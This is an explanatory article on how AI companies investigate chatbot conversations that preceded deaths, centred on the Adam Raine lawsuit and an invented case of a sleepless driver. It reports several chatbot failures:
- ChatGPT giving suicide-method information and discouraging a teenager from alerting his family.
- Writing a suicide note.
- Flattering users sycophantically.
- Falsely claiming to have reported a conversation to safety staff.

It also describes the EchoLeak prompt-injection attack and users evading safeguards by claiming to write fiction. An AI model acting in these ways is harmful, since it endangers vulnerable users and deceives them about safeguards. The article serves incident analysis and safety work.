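# How AI Companies Investigate Chatbot Conversations That Preceded a Death or Injury

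## What is investigated and what counts as a root cause

A chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Many people discuss private troubles with chatbots, and some have died or come to harm after weeks or months of such conversations. The company behind the chatbot may then open an incident investigation to find out what its system did, why, and what to change.

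Nobody knows how often chatbot conversations precede a death or injury. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives counts from two public collections, using a language model to sort the entries. The AI Incident Database had two cases involving chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The American entries in the OECD's monitor rose from eight to 77. Both collections depend heavily on news stories, so part of the rise may reflect increased press attention.

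Suppose a company learns that a user died after four months of nightly conversations with its chatbot. The company needs to find out what the user and the chatbot wrote, what other information the system had when it produced each reply, whether any part of the service detected signs of danger, and what the staff then did. This is urgent because other users may be getting similar replies. The hardest task is working out which change would make another death less likely. Outsiders often can't do this work because the company holds most of the evidence. Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR on a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot and kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend.

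### The parts of a chatbot service

A message passes through several pieces of software and sometimes reaches a person. It starts in the interface, the app or web page where the user types. Designers can put safeguards here. For example, ChatGPT suggests taking a break during very long sessions, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025).

Software then combines the message with text that the user normally does not see. This text includes the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and goes to the model with every conversation. It can also include information from earlier conversations, carried over by a feature called memory. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a separate store of notes about danger signs, called "safety summaries." A specially trained model writes them,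 the service keeps them for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only when a serious safety concern arises.

The model takes in all of this and writes the reply. Its behavior comes largely from post-training, the training done after the developer has built the base model. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to point people towards crisis lines, but it conceded in August 2025 that parts of this training may degrade as a conversation gets longer.

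Classifiers are separate models that score messages for a kind of content, such as self-harm. A flag, the mark a classifier puts on a message, may block a reply, send the conversation onward, or lead to nothing. OpenAI says that when its system let through content it should have blocked, the classifier had usually scored the content as less serious than it was.

Human review is the last stage. Escalation means passing a flagged conversation to a human reviewer, an emergency contact or the police. In August 2025 OpenAI escalated threats against other people to a small team, which could ban the account and refer an imminent threat to the police. It did not refer self-harm to the police, citing the user's privacy. According to a document from October 2025, OpenAI may notify parents when the system and trained reviewers detect possible serious self-harm by a teenager. People also read chats for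 reasons unrelated to safety. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that workers read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the models. An investigator who finds that a person had read a conversation should therefore ask why.

The user's transcript contains only the messages exchanged with the chatbot, as the user saw them. The company's activity log can also contain the system prompt, retrieved memory, classifier scores, model version and timestamps.

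### Five terms and one invented conversation

In an invented case, a man talks to a chatbot every night for four months about a business he hopes to start. The memory feature stores a note that he dislikes advice to slow down. He sleeps less and less. One evening he writes that he has not slept for two nights, has never felt better, and will drive until morning to meet an investor. The chatbot praises his energy and plans the route. A self-harm classifier gives the message a low score. He falls asleep at the wheel and dies. OpenAI has itself said that when a sleepless user believes he can drive around the clock, ChatGPT "may not recognize this as dangerous".

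The crash is an *incident*, an event in which the use or failure of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Because the definition includes use, an incident doesn't require a malfunction. A *hazard* is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. If another user gets the same praise and goes to bed unharmed, that conversation is a hazard but not an incident.

The *proximate cause* is the cause closest to the harm. For a coroner, that would be the driver falling asleep at the wheel, while for a company examining its own system, it is the chatbot's reply with the route. Researchers who classify large numbers of cases tend to identify only this cause. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children and assigns each a single "primary failure mode", the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. This is useful for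 counting incidents, but an engineer can learn little from it about what to fix.

A *contributing factor* is a condition that made the harm more likely but was not enough to cause it alone. The man's exhaustion, the stored note and the classifier's narrow scope were all contributing factors. Under a nearly identical test in the International Civil Aviation Organization's rules for accident investigations, a condition counts as a contributing factor if removing it would have made the accident less likely or less severe.

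A *root cause* is an underlying condition which, if corrected, would make a whole class of incidents less likely. In the invented case, a good candidate is post-training that rewarded replies users liked, which can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or welfare. Correcting that training would help the sleepless driver and also a patient who wants praise for stopping her medicine. Another candidate is the lack of any test for sycophancy before release. Medical writers often use a stricter definition. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system*, a study of surgical incidents at a Scottish hospital, defines a root cause as the element whose correction would *prevent* similar incidents. Few changes to a chatbot could meet that standard, since the same model talks to millions of people in different circumstances.

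### Where root cause analysis comes from, and why its name misleads

Engineers developed root cause analysis to find hidden faults behind poor performance in mechanical production. The petrochemical, nuclear, aerospace and aviation industries then adapted it, according to *Training health care professionals in root cause analysis*. In the mid-1990s, the body that accredits American hospitals introduced the method for serious incidents, according to *Team experiences of the root cause analysis process after a sentinel event*.

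*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (Wong and Pawlicki, 2025) traces how ideas about accidents have changed since the 1930s, when Heinrich pictured an accident as a row of falling dominoes and attributed most of them to the worker. In 1990 Reason compared safety barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by front-line workers, while others are flaws in equipment design, staffing or training. Leveson argued in 2004 that an accident can happen even when no component has failed, because the components interact badly.

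Leveson's point applies well to chatbots. In the invented case, the memory feature stored a real preference, and the classifier correctly detected no talk of self-harm. Both worked as intended, but the man still got his route.

The best-known tool of root cause analysis can miss most of a problem's causes. Toyota's engineers taught their staff to ask "why" five times to get to the bottom of a problem. *The problem with '5 whys'* (Card, 2016) applies this method to the case of a hospital patient who received another patient's medicine. Nobody had checked the patient's wristband because it was missing, it was missing because the printer had broken, and the printer had broken because of a label jam caused by poor design. Another team could just as reasonably start with two patients with similar names sharing a room and end with a norovirus outbreak among the nurses and a culture of haste. A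 full diagram of the case has more than 75 causes and contributing factors, and the five questions identify only one or two of them.

Card also argues that the deepest cause is not always the best one to fix. If nurses could not give a drug without first checking the wristband, the state of the printer would hardly matter. Similarly, reliably blocking a chatbot's last dangerous reply might protect people sooner than correctly working out how training went wrong, although understanding the training failure would help prevent more kinds of harm.

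*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) argues that the name itself leads investigators to look for a single cause at the end of a single chain of events. It describes a hospital where a patient received the wrong lens in a cataract operation. The investigators recommended a new protocol, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens. *Removal of "Causes" in Final Reports* (2023), a position paper from the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), proposes removing the word "cause" from accident reports altogether and using "contributing factors" instead.

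Doubts about root cause analysis are even stronger for suicide. Haylor, Sparkes and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature on investigations in community mental health care in *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*. Root cause analysis dominates that literature, but researchers in several of the studies considered it a poor match for rare, complex events in which many factors interact over time. England's National Health Service has since moved away from it. The review covers only sixteen articles, and the services in them had a duty of care that a chatbot company may not share. But the objection also applies to chatbot conversations, because they can build up over several months and an investigator can easily reduce them to their final messages.

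Some experimental evidence indicates that root causes determine outcomes less than the name suggests. For *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), researchers rebuilt and reran incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser. Differences between root causes explained 18% of the variance in how often harm occurred, while differences between the individual rebuilt incidents explained 75%. These were security failures that involved no people in distress, so the figures do not apply to chatbot conversations, but two conversations with the same root cause can probably also end very differently. The term is still usable if investigators expect several root causes and continue to list the contributing factors.

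### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) has the most developed scheme for sorting the causes of incidents with recent AI systems. It draws on the study of human error in fields such as aviation, and arranges causes in a chain with three kinds of link.

*System factors* are features of design and development that stay the same from one use to the next: training data and human feedback, learning methods, the system prompt, and the scaffolding (the code that passes text between the user, the model and its tools). A fault in any of these can produce a whole class of incidents. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

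*Contextual factors* are specific to the occasion, such as an unclear or conflicting task, a faulty tool, or missing, false or malicious information.

*Cognitive errors* are flaws in what the system visibly does, and Ezell and colleagues group them by the step at which they occur. The system may overlook an input (observation), miss its significance (understanding), choose badly among possible actions (decision-making), or carry out its choice badly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues use these labels to describe behaviour and suggest what to check next, without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

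Cognitive errors are the factors closest to the harm, and they result from the other two kinds. In the invented case, post-training had made the model prone to flattery, and the stored note and the man's high spirits triggered it. The model then made an error of understanding by treating two nights without sleep as good news. Each factor also suggests a different fix, in training, in the memory feature or in the handling of that kind of message. The boundaries between the kinds are not sharp, and Ezell and colleagues advise classifying a factor wherever it best helps to find a remedy.

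The scheme produces hypotheses, and outsiders seldom have the records needed to test them. Ezell and colleagues show this with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant that let attackers extract confidential data through instructions hidden in an email. They could not tell from public information whether the model had mistaken the hidden command for a genuine request or had identified it as malicious and followed it anyway. They therefore add a list of records that companies should keep.

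The scheme fits chatbots less well because it is for agents and defines a cognitive error as a failure to perform the intended task. A lonely person may not have set a task. The invented driver asked for a route and got a correct one, so there was no such failure. Ezell and colleagues also count an undesirable task, such as manipulating a customer into a purchase, as an error, so the scheme could still cover some chatbot conversations. But someone must first decide what a good reply would have been, and in a conversation about despair or elation that is as much a clinical judgement as a technical one.

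The larger gap concerns the user, who appears in this scheme mainly as a source of prompts, which may be vague or conflict with other instructions. The list of factors has no entry for age, illness or isolation, or for how months of replies can change a person and, in turn, the messages they write. *Whose Risks Count?*'s (2026) coding rules, applied to 1,901 AI incidents, separate harm that arises in a system's own outputs from harm that arises from people's interaction with the system, such as through manipulation or over-reliance. But the rules allow only one such code per incident, and a death after a long conversation could easily need both. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their list is incomplete for particular domains. An investigator of chatbot deaths would do well to keep their chain and add the user's condition, and how it changes over time, as further factors.

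### What the inquiry is not

In content moderation, a moderator or a classifier decides whether a message or an account currently breaks the rules and what to do about it. The driver in the invented example broke no rule, so a moderator could have read every word and correctly found no violation.

A lawsuit decides whether a company is liable to particular people, and the complaint that opens it contains allegations. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1192* (2025), they allege that design choices nurtured dependency and that safeguards failed. An investigator can treat such claims as leads to check. In aviation, under ICAO's definition, identifying a cause does not imply fault or liability.

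An evaluation is a repeatable test of model behaviour with a defined score. Companies run evaluations before release, but they can only test for problems someone has thought of. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the update had been among the top scorers on intelligence and safety evaluations. OpenAI had no sycophancy test ready, so the evaluations missed the problem. Staff did a small root cause analysis only afterwards, when they went back through the update's components and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

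### How a company finds out

Emails from users sometimes prompt a company to investigate. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that the company's investigations team was then searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

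Support tickets are a more ordinary but unreliable route. Allan Brooks spent about three weeks in a delusion that ChatGPT had encouraged, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, later analysed the full conversation (Fortune, 2025). ChatGPT told Brooks that it had reported the conversation to OpenAI's safety teams, but OpenAI confirmed to Adler that the chatbot had no means of doing so. When Brooks contacted the support team himself, he received several automated messages before he reached a person, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*.

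Journalists have found many cases on their own. The New York Times counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, nine of whom were hospitalized and three of whom died. Families find transcripts on a phone or laptop, and police investigating a death may ask the company for records. Other cases emerge through lawsuits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) covered one in which a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's suicide. Regulators also make inquiries. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* reported in June 2026 that several American states had sent OpenAI a subpoena over user safety.

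Companies also search their own traffic. OpenAI describes AI reviewers that check millions of conversations for misbehaviour by its models, including misbehaviour that users did not notice. Such a search can find a dangerous conversation while it is still going on, but it cannot show what happened after the user closed the app, because in the company's records a person who has died looks much like one who has stopped using the product.

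## When a conversation can be called a cause of a death

"The chatbot caused this death" can mean three things. It can mean that the chatbot's replies fell short of a standard set by the company or its clinical advisers. It can also mean that the replies made death more likely than good replies would have. In its strongest sense, it means that this person would not have died without the replies.

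These do not always occur together, as the invented case of the sleepless driver shows. The chatbot was wrong to praise his energy and plan his route, and it would still have been wrong if he had gone to bed. Its replies probably added risk, because a warning would have kept some people in his state off the road. But nobody can observe whether a warning would have stopped him.

Suppose that 1,000 people in similar danger get a bad reply and four of them die, while only three would have died after a good reply. The bad reply raised the risk of death by a third and was decisive in one of the four deaths, but the transcripts may not show which one. Epidemiologists calculate the share of deaths in which the bad reply was decisive as (R − 1)/R, where R is the risk after the bad reply divided by the risk after a good one. Here R is 4/3, so the share is a quarter. R has to exceed 2 before the bad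 reply is more likely than not to have been decisive in a death picked at random from the group. The formula assumes that the bad reply saved nobody. Evidence about a particular person can raise or lower the probability that the reply was decisive in that person's death.

A developer can find and correct wrong behaviour without knowing whether it was decisive in any death. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company did this by writing guides to good and bad replies, asking clinicians to review them, and retraining its model. OpenAI estimated that replies about suicide and self-harm then fell short of the guides 65% less often. In a sample of 630 replies on hard cases, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o had given. None of these figures measures deaths. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of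 the time, so even identifying wrong behaviour is partly a matter of judgement.

### How many users would die whatever the chatbot did

In the same post, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. Four months later, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million. Chatterjee multiplied 900 million by 0.15% and got 1.35 million people a week.

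That number is a rough estimate, and OpenAI warned that it may change significantly as its methods improve. OpenAI compared detecting these conversations to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The number also counts people who seem to be talking about suicide, most of whom will not die by suicide.

To estimate how many users will, one can start from the general population. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, which is roughly 9 in every 100,000. ChatGPT did not exist until late 2022, so this rate cannot include any effect it has had. If ChatGPT's users die at the same rate, then:

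900,000,000 × 9 / 100,000 = 81,000 deaths a year, or about 1,560 a week.

The true figure could be much higher or lower because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population. Few are small children, who almost never die by suicide, and suicide rates differ several-fold between countries. Each additional death per 100,000 users adds 9,000 to the yearly total.

The number of these deaths that would follow a conversation about suicide depends on how often people close to death have such conversations. The table assumes that the chatbot affects no one. The first row uses OpenAI's figure for all users, and the other two use guesses.

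| Share of users who die by suicide that discussed suicidal plans with ChatGPT in their last week | Deaths a year that follow such a conversation |
|---|---|
| 0.15%, the same as all users | about 120 |
| 10% | about 8,100 |
| 50% | about 40,500 |

The figure in the first row is almost certainly too low, since people who are about to end their lives must be more likely than others to write about it. So even a harmless chatbot with this many users would probably produce thousands of transcripts a year from people who discussed suicide and then died. Despair leads people both to the conversation and to the death, so the order of the two events proves little about whether the conversation contributed to the death.

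Such conversations are also poor predictors of death. Even if every user who died in a given week had been among the 1.35 million, only about one in 870 of that group would have died that week.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar figure in a September 2025 interview. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the parents of Adam Raine, quotes his estimate that "about 1,500 people a week" had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. That is close to the number of suicides the general suicide rate would predict among all users, including those who never mentioned suicide to the chatbot. It should not be read as a count of deaths that followed such conversations, let alone deaths that ChatGPT caused.

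This calculation doesn't show that the chatbot causes no deaths. If it raised suicides among its users by 1%, about 810 more people would die each year, and nobody knows the baseline well enough to detect the increase. Benefits could also hide harms. If a chatbot prevented 2,000 suicides a year and caused about 1,000 others, the total would fall despite the deaths it caused. The calculation also treats all conversations alike, but an investigator has a particular transcript and needs to consider what the chatbot wrote and what a better reply might have changed.

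### The death of Adam Raine

Adam Raine's case is the best documented. Most of what the public knows about his conversations comes from his parents' complaint, which quotes selected passages at length. Its claims about OpenAI's conduct are allegations. The New York Times' *A Teen Was Suicidal. ChatGPT Was the Friend He Confided In* (2025) adds interviews with his family.

He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, for geometry, chemistry and Spanish. At the end of November he told ChatGPT that he felt emotionally numb and saw no meaning in life. The chatbot answered with sympathy and encouraged him to think about what did feel meaningful. In December he wrote that when his anxiety was bad, knowing that he could end his life calmed him. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch". In January 2025 he asked about methods of suicide, and ChatGPT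 gave him information.

Edelson PC describes four suicide attempts between 22 March and 4 April, all of which he reported to ChatGPT. The chatbot repeatedly urged him to tell someone or contact a helpline, but at other times it steered him away from his family. In late March he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign in his room so someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to and added, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." On 10 April it offered to help him write a letter to his parents. In the early hours of 11 April he sent a photograph of his preparations, and the chatbot answered his technical questions about them. He died that day. His father found the conversations while searching his phone for an explanation.

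The parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 scored above 50% confidence and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April, yet the last photograph scored 0%. The parents present these as scores that OpenAI recorded at the time. An investigator should confirm this in the activity log, because OpenAI also offers a moderation classifier to outside developers, so anyone with the transcript could have scored the messages later. If the scores date from the conversations, the company had signs of danger for months.

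The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. This figure is weaker evidence because the complaint does not separate out messages that mentioned suicide while recommending a helpline.

The teenager's parents sued in August 2025. Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications, told employees that some of the responses in his last days showed where "our safeguards did not work as intended", The New York Times reported. This comes close to conceding wrong behaviour, but OpenAI could consistently deny that the behaviour was decisive, as it did in a court filing that November. It argued that a full reading of the chat history shows that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

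In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its response included "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances", that the original complaint had quoted selectively, and that it had given the transcripts to the court under seal. In December it added that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

In February 2026, the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) coordinated the case with 11 other suits against OpenAI. The company supported the coordination, and Matthew Raine, Adam's father, opposed it. The judge paused all 12 suits until a coordination judge took over, and barred new motions about evidence in the meantime. In October, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported four new private suits that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to join the group. Eight state attorneys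 general sued the company separately on the same day.

### The parents' causal argument

The parents' argument has four steps:

1. OpenAI rewrote its rules so that ChatGPT would stay in conversations about suicide, and designed GPT-4o to validate users and keep them talking.
2. These choices produced the replies that Adam received.
3. The replies deepened his reliance on the chatbot, turned him away from his family and gave him practical help.
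4. All this was a substantial factor in his death.

OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to refuse requests for self-harm content. In May 2024 the company replaced them with the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, which instructed ChatGPT to offer crisis resources but not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI moved self-harm from a list of disallowed content to a section on taking extra care. Edelson PC describes the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the text it quotes covers only content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. In practice the old chatbot may have been as strict as the parents allege, since a member of OpenAI's safety team told The New York Times that an earlier version gave a helpline number and did not otherwise engage.

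It is harder to show that the rule changes caused the replies. The parents point out that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February revision, but his worsening condition could explain that rise just as well. The revision also cannot explain why ChatGPT gave him information about methods in January. The May 2024 change came before he began using the chatbot regularly, so his transcript contains no period under the old rules for comparison. The February version still included the rule that ChatGPT "must not encourage or enable self-harm". Some of the replies in the complaint appear to break that rule, so the problem may be at least partly that the model did not follow its instructions. A replay, which reruns part of the conversation with one condition changed, could test the effect of the rules better than comparing dates.

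The parents argue that ChatGPT should have ended the conversations. The OpenAI safety team member said that experts had advised the company that continued dialogue may offer better support, and that users found it jarring to be cut off. The parents' case does not depend on this point, because a chatbot can keep talking to a suicidal teenager without answering questions about his preparations or discouraging him from alerting his family.

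The claim that the replies added risk is the strongest part of the argument. People who know that someone is in danger can intervene, so a reply that keeps them from finding out removes a protection. Practical help can make an attempt more dangerous. A search engine does not fit its answers to months of confidences, which weakens the reply OpenAI could make that the same information is available through a web search. Annika Schoene, an AI safety researcher at Northeastern University, told the New York Times that chatbots differ in their "level of personalization and speed". Added risk is therefore likely, though nobody has measured how much.

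The last step uses the legal term "substantial factor." In California, a substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. Courts generally do not count conduct as a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it, so it may still matter whether he would have died without the chatbot's replies. His parents believe he would be alive if not for the chatbot. The newspaper's view was that nobody can know with certainty why he took his life or what might have prevented it.

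### OpenAI's causal argument

OpenAI's case, as press reports of its filing give it, runs as follows:

1. Adam had significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT.
2. ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.
3. He used the service in ways that the company did not permit, intend or foresee.
4. His death was therefore not caused by ChatGPT.

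Even if the first three statements are true, the conclusion follows only if we also assume that earlier illness or misuse by the user removes the company's contribution.

Earlier illness raises a person's risk before the chatbot writes anything, and a bad reply can raise it further. Adam's illness would make the replies irrelevant only if he would have died at about the same time without them. His history gives that idea some support, since he was in danger before he started using ChatGPT. But he had also lived with suicidal thoughts for years, which suggests that something changed in his last months, and the chatbot is one of several possible causes of that change. A person's known vulnerability is also a reason to expect more from a safeguard, because crisis safeguards exist for people who are already at risk.

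The 100 referrals show that part of the chatbot's safety training worked, which a reader who saw only the complaint's excerpts could easily underestimate. But they don't cancel the bad replies, and the total means little without knowing when the chatbot made them. Edelson PC puts the traffic at more than 650 messages a day by the end. The investigator has to look at what the chatbot wrote after each attempt and when he was deciding whether to tell his mother.

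OpenAI's filing, as quoted by NBC, used broad wording on misuse, listing "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Adam got around safeguards by claiming that he was writing a story. But according to the New York Times, ChatGPT had given him the idea by offering information for "writing or world-building". If so, the chatbot's own replies partly caused the misuse. It is also hard to call a suicidal user unforeseeable when OpenAI's rules had included instructions for that situation since at least May 2024.

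Misuse may still matter in court, where it can affect who must pay. For an engineer, it is another contributing factor and a useful one to identify, because a safeguard that fails when one user says a request is for a story will also fail for others who say the same.

In February 2026 OpenAI asked the public to reserve judgement on such cases, because they have "many factors and circumstances" that the first filings often leave out. That is a fair request when the claim is that a conversation was decisive in a death, but it gives the company no reason to delay correcting replies it already considers wrong.

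### Many causes, and why the log is not enough

Suicide seldom has a single cause, which complicates both arguments. "It's rarely one thing," Jonathan Singer, a suicide prevention expert at Loyola University Chicago, told The New York Times. In the two years before his death, Adam had lost his place on the basketball team and had finished the school year online because a longstanding bowel illness flared up. He was taking medication, sleeping late and seeing fewer people. But his grades had improved, he went to the gym with his brother almost every night, and he was looking forward to going back to school.

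Research supports Singer's remark. In 2017 Franklin and colleagues pooled 365 studies from five decades and found that no known risk factor, taken alone, predicted suicide much better than chance. Mental illness is very common among people who die by suicide, but most people with a mental illness do not die that way. Illness usually combines with other factors, such as a loss, isolation, or easy access to a dangerous method. Several countries have cut their suicide rates by restricting access to a common method, without treating anyone's illness. Those measures could not have worked if earlier illness ruled out every other cause.

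Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* uses the same uncertainty to argue against blaming chatbots. Psychiatrists often fail to foresee their own patients' suicides, and in one review about half of the people who died had denied any suicidal intent in the preceding week or month. Techdirt concludes that lawsuits depend on knowledge that experts lack. This is a good objection to anyone who is certain that a chatbot was decisive. It is weaker against the claim that a chatbot added to the risk, and Techdirt accepts that a chatbot can make a crisis worse. Experts who could not predict a suicide may also still be able to explain it afterwards, when more evidence is available. These denials make chat logs more valuable as evidence, since the logs may contain things the person never told a doctor.

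A chat log holds only what someone typed. A *psychological autopsy*, a structured inquiry into a dead person's state of mind, can fill some of the gaps. Edwin Shneidman and colleagues in Los Angeles developed the method in the 1950s to help the coroner decide whether unclear deaths were suicides. Interviewers ask relatives, friends and clinicians prepared questions, then compare the answers with medical, school or work records to build a timeline of the person's health, losses, relationships and earlier suicide attempts.

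In the Raine case, such an inquiry could check OpenAI's first premise. As Bloomberg Law describes it, the evidence for his earlier risk factors is what he told the chatbot. Doctors, teachers and friends might confirm his account or date the risk factors differently. They might also know whether he ever acted on any of the 100 referrals, and whether he began to withdraw before or after his heavy use of ChatGPT. Heavy use before the withdrawal would support his parents' account of displacement, while withdrawal before the heavy use would make it more likely that he turned to the chatbot for refuge and it then failed to help him.

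The death of Sophie Rottenberg, the woman who kept her suicidal thoughts from everyone except ChatGPT, shows what each kind of evidence contributes. Chatterjee had access to nearly 1,800 pages of her conversations and interviewed her mother. The log shows that the chatbot twice refused to write her suicide note and then wrote it. It also shows that the chatbot recommended the American crisis line 988, but not whether she called. Her family knew about her anxiety and poor sleep. Her mother believes that without the chatbot Sophie would have confided in someone, and "might be alive today". In a psychological autopsy, investigators could test part of that belief by finding out whether she had confided in people during earlier troubles, before she had a chatbot.

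The method has serious weaknesses. The people interviewed are grieving, and their grief and knowledge of the death may affect how they remember the past. Reading the transcripts can alter their memories further. Adam's parents, for example, said they had not realised how much he was suffering until they read his. It is best to interview relatives before they read the transcripts, or at least to record which memories came first. Relatives who are suing and the company both have a stake in the answer, so an independent team is preferable to either side's experts.

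A single autopsy can make it more or less plausible that a chatbot's replies were decisive, but measuring added risk requires a comparison group. Researchers could match users who died with users who had written similar things to the same chatbot and survived, then check whether the two groups had received different replies. OpenAI has more than a million such conversations a week, so it would have many survivors to compare. But it would have to link its accounts to death records to find out which users had died.

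## Reading the transcript as evidence

Investigators need to read the conversations accurately, whether they are assessing a single death or comparing users who died with users who survived. Ezell and colleagues describe companies' internal incident analysis as mostly non-public and unstandardized, so investigators have no accepted procedure for analyzing a chatbot transcript. They can assemble one from published lists of useful records, the methods social scientists use to code text, and ordinary practices for handling digital evidence.

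### From the chat window to the activity log

Records can disappear while people are still deciding whether to investigate. As soon as the company learns of a death or injury, it should suspend automatic deletion for the account and copy everything it holds. It should also compute a hash of the copy, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file, and list everyone who opens the copy. Otherwise a family's lawyers will have good reason to doubt the record.

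Families often have their own copy of the transcript, and its format affects how useful it is as evidence. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied the conversations of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Files in ChatGPT's official export format included the model's name and the time of each message, while PDFs had no timestamps. For nearly half of the participants, the researchers could not tell which model had written the replies. A family that wants to preserve evidence should request the official export as well as save screenshots.

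The export also contains more than the user sees on the screen. ChatGPT stores a conversation as a branching tree, and a new branch starts whenever the user edits an earlier message or asks for a different reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation so that they could count messages, but someone investigating a death should keep every branch. If ChatGPT refused a request and the user asked for new replies until it answered, the refusal is on an abandoned branch, and someone who reads only the final branch will not learn that the safeguard worked at first. The tree also contains messages hidden from the user that can influence the replies.

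The next step is to rebuild what the model received before it wrote each reply: the system prompt, any retrieved memory, and as much of the earlier conversation as the service passed on. Suppose that the records of the sleepless driver from the invented case look like this:

| Week | Transcript | Activity log |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | The man complains about advice to slow down. | The memory feature saves a note that he dislikes such advice. |
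| 9 | The replies become more enthusiastic. | The company had moved his account to a new model version the day before. |
| 16 | He reports two nights without sleep, and the chatbot plans his route. | The model's input included the saved note. The self-harm classifier gave his message a low score. |

Someone with only the transcript would probably conclude that the user's excitement had prompted the chatbot's enthusiasm in week 9. The log shows that there was also a new model version, which is an equally plausible cause.

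A model's public name does not identify its version, because companies update models without renaming them. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusion in conversations that took place in May, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*. Anyone who blamed the withdrawn update would therefore probably be examining the wrong version. Other versions of GPT-4o could be sycophantic too, but an engineer would then have to look for a cause that remained after the withdrawal. Ezell and colleagues ask companies to keep a change log for every version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods, as well as changes to the surrounding code.

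### Which record can test which cause

Ezell and colleagues match each kind of record to the causes it can help test: system factors (design and training), contextual factors (the circumstances of the particular occasion) or cognitive errors (visible flaws in behaviour). The table lists the records most relevant to a chatbot.

| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
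| System prompt | yes | no | no |
| User's messages | no | yes | no |
| Outside information, such as web pages | no | yes | no |
| Logs of other components, including classifiers | yes | no | no |
| Model's reasoning traces | yes | yes | yes |
| Model's replies and actions | yes | yes | yes |
| Timestamps and identifiers | yes | yes | yes |
| System documents and change logs | yes | no | no |
| Information that a tool stores about the user | no | yes | no |
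| Model version and random settings | yes | yes | yes |
| Access to the model itself | yes | yes | yes |

The last two rows are useful mainly for running the conversation again.

A transcript contains only two of these records, the user's messages and the model's replies. The replies could reflect any of the three kinds of cause, so on their own they seldom show which one was at work. The chatbot might have praised the driver's energy because of its training, because of the saved note, or because it failed to treat his sleeplessness as a danger. All three explanations could be true at once, but the log can narrow them down. If it shows that the note was missing from the model's input that night, the note could not have influenced that reply directly, although it could have shaped earlier replies that were still part of the conversation.

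Some models write working notes, called reasoning traces, before they answer. Ezell and colleagues warn that these notes, which look like the most direct evidence of why a model replied as it did, do not always match the process that produced the answer. GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, did not write any.

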